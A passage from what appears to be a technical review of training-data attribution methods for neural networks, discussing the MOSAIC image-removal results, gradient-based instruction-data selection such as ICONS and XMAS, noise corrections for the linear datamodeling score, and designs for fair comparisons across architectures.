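| GQA, Gemma | 0.051 | 0.543 | −0.755 | 0.183 |
| VizWiz, Qwen | 0.021 | 0.584 | −0.793 | 0.279 |
| VizWiz, Gemma | 0.052 | 0.571 | −0.774 | −0.063 |
| CheXpert, Qwen | 0.145 | 0.737 | −0.606 | 0.570 |
| CheXpert, Gemma | 0.026 | 0.795 | −0.797 | 0.850 |

*Spearman correlation between scores with and without the image. Overlap is the number of examples in both lists divided by the number in either.*

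The correlations for examples in either list, from −0.564 to −0.797, are surprising because two unrelated rankings would have a correlation near zero. A value close to −0.8 means the rankings are nearly reversed, as if the examples that mattered most with the image mattered least without it.

The way MOSAIC selects examples could produce most of this negative correlation. To save computation, it uses gradient similarity to retrieve a list of candidates for each query, then calculates full influence scores only for those. The lists retrieved with and without the image had very few examples in common. Suppose the list with the image contains A, B and C, and the list without it contains D, E and F. If missing examples count as having zero influence, A, B and C rank above D, E and F with the image and below them without it. The rank correlation is then −0.87, whatever the order within each list.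 For long lists with no overlap, it is −0.86.

The results fit this explanation. The four settings with the least overlap have correlations between −0.755 and −0.797, and the two with more overlap have weaker correlations. The reversal disappears among examples in both lists. CheXpert with Gemma has the most negative correlation for examples in either list and the most positive for examples in both.

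The contrast with features is also uneven, because the feature comparison uses the same 8,192 features each time, while the lists of examples change. Yao and colleagues say in an appendix that the most consistent effect is on which examples the method retrieves, which is a narrower finding than a reversal of influence.

It is also unclear whether the change in retrieved examples reflects a real difference in which training examples influence the answers. Since gradients in these models are nearly at right angles to each other, a much smaller edit, such as rewording the question, might also change the list a lot. Retraining the model without the retrieved examples could settle this. If the lists are right, removing the examples retrieved with the image should mainly affect answers the model gives when it has the image, and removing those retrieved without the image should mainly affect answers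 it gives without it. Yao and colleagues did not retrain any models to check this.

They acknowledge that their scores only approximate the effect of retraining, and they leave stronger validation against retraining to future work. The scores also depend on the quality of the autoencoder and its position in the model, and the attention used to match phrases with regions may be unreliable. Models with about 2 billion parameters were near the limit of what the full method could handle on their single GPU.

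### Choosing visual instruction data

Researchers have also used gradients to choose data for visual instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions about images. They tested this related use by retraining larger vision-language models. These tests measure how well a model performs after training on a selected group of examples, so they provide only indirect evidence about the influence of any one example.

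Wu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *ICONS*, chose 20% of LLaVA-665K, a collection of about 665,000 instruction examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Briefly train the model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on a random 5% of the data, using LoRA.
2. Compute a gradient for every training example and for sample questions from each target task. Project each gradient from 339 million numbers to 5,120 and scale it to length 1.
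3. For each task, score the training examples by their average gradient similarity to its sample questions.
4. Give an example one vote for every task on which it ranks in the top 20%, and keep the examples with the most votes.

This is gradient similarity with no curvature correction. Voting avoids having to compare scores between tasks, which have very different spreads.

Wu and colleagues compared ICONS with random selection and several other methods. For each method, they divided the retrained model's score on each of ten tests by the score of a model trained on all the data, then averaged the ratios.

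| Selection method | Uses questions from the target tasks | Performance relative to all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Match between image and text (CLIP-Score) | No | 91.2% |
| Perplexity | No | 91.6% |
| Removing near-duplicates (SemDeDup) | No | 92.6% |
| Similarity of internal activity (RDS), with voting | Yes | 95.2% |
| Random | No | 95.8% |
| Gradient similarity, summed over tasks | Yes | 96.4% |
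| Clusters of internal activity (COINCIDE) | No | 97.4% |
| ICONS | Yes | 98.6% |

Random selection beat most of the simple methods, so they are weak baselines. RDS is the most informative control because it used the same sample questions and voting as ICONS but compared the model's internal activations instead of gradients. ICONS scored 3.4 points higher than RDS, which suggests that gradients contain useful information. But without voting to combine the scores, gradient similarity was only 0.6 points better than random selection, so much of ICONS's success depends on the voting.

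ICONS's lead over random selection is also uncertain. Over three runs, ICONS averaged 98.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and random selection averaged 95.8% with a standard deviation of 2.7. The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so the 2.8-point gap could be due to chance. In *CoIDO*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the subset that Wu and colleagues had released, and it reached 97.1%. They also estimated that selecting the data with ICONS and then training on it took about a quarter more computation than training on the full dataset, although later projects can reuse the selected subset.

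Wu and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the image. They computed each training example's gradient twice, once with its image and once with random noise in its place, and used the difference to select data. Unlike the image-removal test in MOSAIC, this one included retraining. The score rose from 63.1 to 64.3 on the English version of MMBench, a multiple-choice test that relies heavily on images, but fell from 70.8 to 69.5 on ScienceQA, where models can often answer without the image.

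Wu and colleagues conclude that the method helps on tasks that depend on vision. But scores also fell slightly on TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, and on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, and both tests require looking at the image. All the changes are small enough that chance could explain them.

Naharas and colleagues doubt that gradient similarity suits vision-language models. They argue that the part of the gradient that links images to text overwhelms the parts specific to images or to text, so comparing whole gradients works poorly. They found that none of the earlier methods they tested consistently beat random selection across subset sizes, though they did not test ICONS.

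Their alternative, XMAS, groups training examples by how strongly a small model's text tokens attend to its image tokens during training. Training on 10% of LLaVA-665K selected this way preserved 95.4% of the performance from the full dataset. Including attention within the text and within the image reduced this to 94.0%. The links between image and text therefore seem useful for choosing data, but their proof that similar attention implies similar gradients covers only a one-layer transformer.

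Dong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *OnceSelect*, compared many of these methods using 15% of the image-based examples in the same collection. Their own method, OnceSelect, reached 99.2% of full performance, compared with 96.3% for XMAS and 95.7% for random selection. Selecting by length reached only 84.4%, and selecting by perplexity 80.9%. They did not test ICONS.

OnceSelect uses no gradients from the model being trained. It sorts examples with a fixed CLIP model and a small classifier, and favours varied examples that are hard for the classifier to place. The same subset also worked for other models. Qwen3-VL-4B did better after training on the subset than on all the data, with a relative score of 106.7%. A method can therefore select good training data without information about how a particular model learned from it, so success at selecting data is weak evidence that a method can trace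 a model's answers to their sources.

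## What a fair comparison across architectures requires

Retraining is the most direct way to check an attribution method on a new kind of model. But the resulting scores for two models can differ even when the method is equally accurate on both. One cause is random variation between training runs, which lowers the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

### How retraining noise lowers the LDS

Vary and colleagues worked out the size of this effect. Suppose an evaluator trains R models on each random subset of the data, each with a different random seed, and averages their outputs. The average consists of the expected output, which the method is trying to predict, and some leftover noise. The noise has no connection with the method's predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged, but it increases the variance of the outputs. A correlation is the covariance divided by both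 standard deviations, so

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Here λ is the noise ratio, the variance between models trained on the same subset divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. The formula applies to the Pearson correlation. Testing more subsets does not remove the bias, but training more models on each subset reduces it.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ from 28,000 training runs on three combinations of model and data. The first was a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. The other two were text transformers. BERT was trained on QNLI to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia text from WikiText-2. The table shows what an evaluator would measure for a method with a true correlation of 0.50 on all three.

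| Model and data | Noise ratio λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

*Measured Pearson correlation when the true correlation is 0.50. The noise ratios are medians over queries.*

With five seeds, a common choice, the method looks about a fifth worse on the ResNet than on the transformers. A method with a true correlation of 0.60 on the ResNet would have a measured correlation of only 0.46.

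In this case, the bias works against the convolutional network, but that doesn't mean convolutional networks are noisier in general. Vary and colleagues trained the ResNet from random parameters, whereas BERT and GPT-2 started from the same pretrained parameters in every run, which probably made their runs more alike. They used SGD for the ResNet and BERT, and AdamW for GPT-2. They also reused each GPT-2 seed across all the subsets, so any effect of a seed that is the same for every subset cancels out of their estimate of λ for GPT-2.

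How much data the evaluator removes also matters. If the effects of training examples add up, the variance between random subsets is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the share kept. Removing 1% of the data instead of half makes this variance about 25 times smaller. If the noise stayed the same, λ for the ResNet would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.12 with five seeds. Tests of MAGIC removed as little as 1% of the data and still gave scores near 1, which was possible because they fixed the starting parameters and data order.

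### Correcting for noise and for too few subsets

An evaluator who trains at least two models on each subset can estimate the noise and subtract it. Let V be the variance of the averaged outputs across subsets, and let s² be the typical variance between models trained on the same subset. Then

corrected correlation = measured correlation × √(V / (V − s²/R)).

If the variance due to the data is 1 for the ResNet, s² is 3.43. With two seeds, V is 1 + 3.43/2, or about 2.72, and a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.30. Subtracting the noise variance from V leaves 1, so multiplying 0.30 by √2.72 recovers the true value. In practice, both variances are estimates, so the correction is less exact. The models used to compute the attribution scores must also have different seeds from the models used to test those scores.

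The LDS normally uses the Spearman correlation, so Vary and colleagues convert the corrected value to a Spearman correlation with a formula that holds when predictions and outputs are jointly normal. In 220 tests, the conversion's average error stayed below 0.006.

Using only a few subsets biases the Spearman correlation in a different way. With M subsets, the correction is

((M + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall) / (M − 2),

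where Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of subsets that the method puts in the right order, minus the share it puts in the wrong order. For normally distributed outputs, a true Spearman correlation of 0.48 would average 0.39 with four subsets, 0.44 with ten and 0.48 with 100. Two studies that use different numbers of subsets can therefore report different scores for equally accurate methods. Averaging over more queries doesn't help, because the bias affects each query in the same direction.

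With these corrections, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed LDS from two seeds per subset, with two to five times fewer retrainings for the same accuracy. Correcting for the number of subsets let 32 subsets match the accuracy of 96 on CIFAR-10. But in that test they averaged 40 training runs for each subset and used 2,000 queries, so it doesn't show that 32 subsets with two runs each would be enough.

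Attribution scores contain noise of their own, since most methods depend on a particular trained model and some also use random projections. Averaging the scores from several models reduces this noise, and a formula of the same form describes the improvement. Vary and colleagues could usually use the scores from two models to forecast the LDS of scores averaged over a larger group to within 0.008, although they needed five models for TRAK on CIFAR-10. With such forecasts, researchers could compare a published result that averaged over 100 networks with one that used far fewer.

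No correction can recover an effect that is too small to measure. When the estimated noise accounts for all the variance in a query's outputs, the estimated variance due to the data is zero or negative, and the corrected correlation is undefined. Vary and colleagues' code limits the size of the correction, so with two seeds, scores remain too low for queries with a noise ratio above about 6. Researchers should report λ for each model alongside the LDS, because a high value shows that the choice of training data has little effect on the output.

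### Crossing architecture with everything else

Noise correction makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't explain why they differ. To find out whether architecture is the cause, researchers have to test each architecture under the same set of conditions. Suppose a method had these corrected scores, which are invented for illustration:

| | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.50 | 0.35 |
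| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Comparing a convolutional network trained with SGD to a transformer trained with AdamW would show a gap of 0.17. In the full table, 0.15 of that gap comes from the optimiser and 0.02 from the architecture. If the transformer scored 0.48 with AdamW as well, the method would perform poorly with AdamW only on the convolutional network. Researchers need all four scores to tell these cases apart.

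The same reasoning applies to the dataset, the training objective, the size of the model and the stage of training. Some of these are easy to vary independently of architecture. For example, MS COCO's photographs have both object labels and captions, so researchers could train two image encoders on the same photographs, once to classify objects and once to match captions. Size is harder to match across architectures, because two networks with the same number of parameters may need different amounts of computation and reach different accuracy. Testing at least two sizes of each architecture would show whether the gap between the architectures depends on size.

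The learning rate needs particular care because it strongly affected the accuracy of AdamW-influence. Using one rate for every network would keep the step size constant but might leave some networks badly trained. Choosing the best rate for each network would avoid that, but the rate would then vary with the architecture. A reasonable compromise is to choose the rate by accuracy on held-out data, then repeat a few combinations at a second rate to see how much the attribution scores change.

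### Treating the methods equally

An attribution method's settings, such as the damping constant, the dimension of the projected gradients and the layers included, may suit a transformer badly if they were chosen on a ResNet. Vary and colleagues projected TRAK's gradients to 20,480 dimensions on CIFAR-10, 4,096 on QNLI and 2,048 on WikiText-2. On GPT-2, TRAK used all the parameters while EK-FAC used only 48 linear layers. These choices were adequate for studying the LDS itself, but such differences would confound a comparison of architectures.

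A fairer procedure would give every method the same number of tuning attempts and the same compute limit on every network. Researchers should tune on different queries and training subsets from those in the final test. Changing only the queries isn't enough, because the same training run supplies the outputs for all of them, so their noise is correlated. Researchers should also test the version of each method designed for the optimiser in use, if there is one.

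Missing code has made it harder to compare methods fairly. Bao and colleagues couldn't test SOURCE on language models because its code was unavailable. *Bergson* now includes the first open-source implementations of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. When Vary and colleagues followed its set-up for GPT-2, EK-FAC scored 0.464, close to the 0.468 previously reported, so results can be reproduced when researchers share a set-up.

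The study should also include BM25 for text and general-purpose embeddings for text and images as simple baselines. These set a minimum standard and help show why a method's LDS falls. An embedding model that doesn't use the attributed network gives the same scores whichever network the researchers test. If its LDS falls from 0.15 on the ResNet to 0.10 on the transformer, its scores can't have caused the drop, so the retrained transformers' outputs must be harder to predict from similarity. An influence method whose LDS falls by the same proportion may not have a specific problem with transformers.

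### Absolute effects as well as ranks

LDS is a rank correlation, so it doesn't measure how much the training data affects a network's output. Suppose the probability of one network's answer varies between 60% and 70% depending on the training subset, while another's varies between 65.0% and 65.1%. A method could have the same LDS on both, but its scores would only help someone who wanted to change the first network's answer.

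Researchers should report how much a model's outputs vary across training subsets, after subtracting noise, in units such as log-probability. Comparing this spread with that of the attribution method's predictions would reveal errors of scale, which the linear datamodeling score (LDS) ignores. Researchers should also remove the top-ranked training examples for each query, retrain, and report the resulting change alongside the change from removing random examples.

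For classifiers, another measure with a natural unit is the smallest number of training examples whose removal changes the prediction. Finding the minimum would take far too many retrainings, so researchers remove examples in order of their attribution scores until the prediction changes. The number removed is an upper limit on the minimum, and a better method finds a smaller group. But Deng and colleagues warn in their survey that this search, like the LDS, assumes that the effects of examples add up. If effects combine differently in transformers, a method could estimate each example's effect correctly and still do badly on both tests.

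Deng and colleagues recommend reporting the LDS, the results of a practical test such as fine-tuning with and without the selected examples, and each method's GPU-hours, storage and peak memory. They are more doubtful about using the detection of mislabelled examples as a test. It usually relies on each example's influence on itself, so it gives little evidence of whether a method can rank training examples for a new query.

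### How many retrainings a small study needs

Two versions of each of the six factors (architecture, dataset, objective, optimiser, size and training stage) give 64 combinations. A standard shortcut is to test a balanced quarter of them. This can separate the average effects of the factors, but it mixes up some of their interactions, such as whether the effect of the optimiser depends on the architecture. Testing every combination of fewer factors would show such interactions more clearly.

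One such study could compare ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters, with ViT-S/16, a vision transformer with about 22 million, both trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs. The researchers would train each model with SGD and with AdamW, starting either from random parameters or from parameters pretrained on a separate image collection, for a total of eight combinations.

| Purpose | Training runs per combination | Training runs for all eight |
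|---|---|---|
| Tuning the methods: 32 subsets, two seeds each | 64 | 512 |
| Final test: 32 other subsets, two seeds each | 64 | 512 |
| Networks for computing attribution scores | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 138 | 1,104 |

The two pretrained networks would each require one longer run. The more usual design of 100 subsets with five seeds would take 4,000 runs for the final test alone. Park and colleagues' figures for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet imply about 17.5 minutes per network on an A100 GPU. At that speed, the 1,104 runs would take 13 days on one GPU, but the networks in this study are larger and would take longer. Crossing all six factors would raise the total to 8,832 runs.

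Two seeds are the minimum for estimating noise, and 32 subsets may be too few. The researchers could start with one combination, measure λ and the uncertainty in the LDS, and add runs if needed. Every method can use the same retrained networks, so testing another method requires no more retraining. Vary and colleagues have published the results of their retraining runs, which others can use to test new methods on those three models.

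This design would still compare only one convolutional network with one transformer. A clear result would show that the method works differently on those two networks, but a claim about convolution and attention in general would need several networks of each type.

### A model from input attribution

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) have already run a controlled comparison across architectures for input attribution, which marks the pixels of an image that affected a classifier's answer. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, they tested 13 methods on eight networks, including ResNet-50, a standard vision transformer and several newer designs. They gave each network the same 1,000 images and processed and scored all the pixel maps in the same way.

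The ranking of methods varied considerably between networks. On one test of whether a map locates the object, the rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM, a popular method designed for convolutional networks, put its strongest pixel inside a box around the object 98% of the time on ResNet-50 but 55% on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention. A random point would land in the box 61% of the time. These results aren't evidence about training-data attribution, because the methods don't estimate the effect of any training example, but the design of the comparison has lessons for both fields.

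A fair comparison requires checking whether a test can distinguish good methods from bad ones. Some methods scored 100% on the box test, but when Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map fell within the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 60%. Another common test gave every method a score near zero, so it could not separate them. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem across 20 measures of input attribution. For some methods on images, the measures agreed on a method's rank clearly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. A study of training-data attribution that reports only one score runs the same risk.

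Nishankar and colleagues also left a result blank when a method had no proper rule for a network's type of attention, instead of running a generic substitute. Results from a substitute could lead readers to mistake an unsuitable implementation for a failure of the method. Comparisons of training-data attribution methods need the same precaution, since software for influence functions may support only some of a network's layers.

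Nishankar and colleagues tested too few networks to detect small differences between methods. Their statistical test treated each network as one observation, so two methods had to differ by more than five places in the average ranking of eleven methods to count as significantly different, and testing more images would not have lowered that threshold. The networks also ranged from 9 million to 88 million parameters, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size. They used public networks that others had trained, so training recipes may have differed too. A study of training-data attribution would have to control those recipes, because they determine how each example affects the model.

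### What dattri and quanda cover

Two software libraries could handle parts of such a study. *dattri* supplies calculations that many methods share, such as products with the inverse Hessian and random projections, and a set of benchmarks. Its tests include leave-one-out retraining, the LDS and finding mislabelled examples, so researchers can see when a method's success depends on the test. In their survey, Deng and colleagues cite *dattri* as progress towards a standard benchmark, but say that such a benchmark must also cover modern language models and diffusion models. DATE-LM provides practical tasks for language models but does not compare these models with other architectures.

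*quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) is a library for evaluating attribution methods. It includes the LDS and several tests that need less retraining. In one, the evaluator merges classes at random, so that cats and lorries might share a label, and trains a network on the merged labels. For a picture of a cat, the top-ranked training image should be another cat, not a lorry. This assumes that the network learned the two groups separately, which may be truer of some architectures than others. In another test, the evaluator replaces the network's parameters with random ones and checks whether the attribution scores change. A method that fails may be measuring mostly the similarity between images and little of what the network learned.

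The first version of quanda focused on image classification, and Bareeva and colleagues planned to add language later. It also computes attributions for one trained network at a time, which suits someone investigating a particular model but puts TRAK at a disadvantage because TRAK relies heavily on averaging over networks. Quanda's *Explainer Wrappers* page now lists connections to *dattri* and to Kronfluence, the software that Vary and colleagues used for EK-FAC.

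Neither library includes networks that pair each architecture with different optimisers, sizes and training stages. Researchers can reuse the code for the methods and tests, but would have to train those networks themselves.

### When retraining is impossible

Even 64 retrainings may be impractical for large models. quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* describes this kind of ground truth as infeasible for large-scale experiments. Researchers have three main substitutes, each of which measures something narrower.

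Planting data is the test of an attribution method that takes the least compute. Researchers add invented facts, backdoor phrases or unusual images to the training set, then check whether the method traces the resulting outputs to them. They know the right answer in advance and need to train only one model. But planted examples are often distinctive, and models usually see them late in training, so a method may find them by resemblance alone. Finding them doesn't show that the method can rank ordinary documents or estimate how much each one affects an output. In a comparison of architectures, one model may also have learned the planted data better than the other. Training a second model of each type without the planted data would let researchers keep only the queries whose answers depend on it.

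Filtering the corpus tests a skill or fact that the model would have learned without intervention. Researchers remove every document with a certain property, retrain the model, and check whether it loses the skill or fact. This can show that the documents mattered as a group, but not which mattered most or whether an attribution method ranked them correctly. A filter can miss paraphrases, and if researchers train only one model on each version of the data, some of the change may come from randomness in training. Filtering also requires at least one extra training run, which is impractical for the largest models.

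Unlearning avoids the extra run by altering the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Some unlearning methods, however, use the same approximations as attribution. Deng and colleagues describe one that removes an example by shifting the parameters by the amount that an influence function predicts. Testing an influence function against a model altered in this way would be circular, because to first order the two must agree even if both are wrong about retraining. The mathematical guarantees for such methods apply to models whose loss has a single minimum, which excludes most neural networks. A 2025 method by Georgiev and colleagues uses TRAK to guide unlearning and worked on ResNet image classifiers, but it has no such guarantee for neural networks, and using it to evaluate TRAK would also be circular. Other unlearning methods avoid the circularity but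 may damage unrelated abilities, which could be mistaken for evidence that the removed examples mattered.

Researchers could first test how far to trust these substitutes on models small enough to retrain. In the eight-combination study, they could plant examples, filter out a category of photographs and unlearn selected images, then check whether each substitute ranks the attribution methods in the same order as retraining does. They would have to check the ResNet and the vision transformer separately, because an unlearning method may imitate retraining well on only one of them. Repeating the check at two or three sizes would show whether the agreement weakens as models grow.
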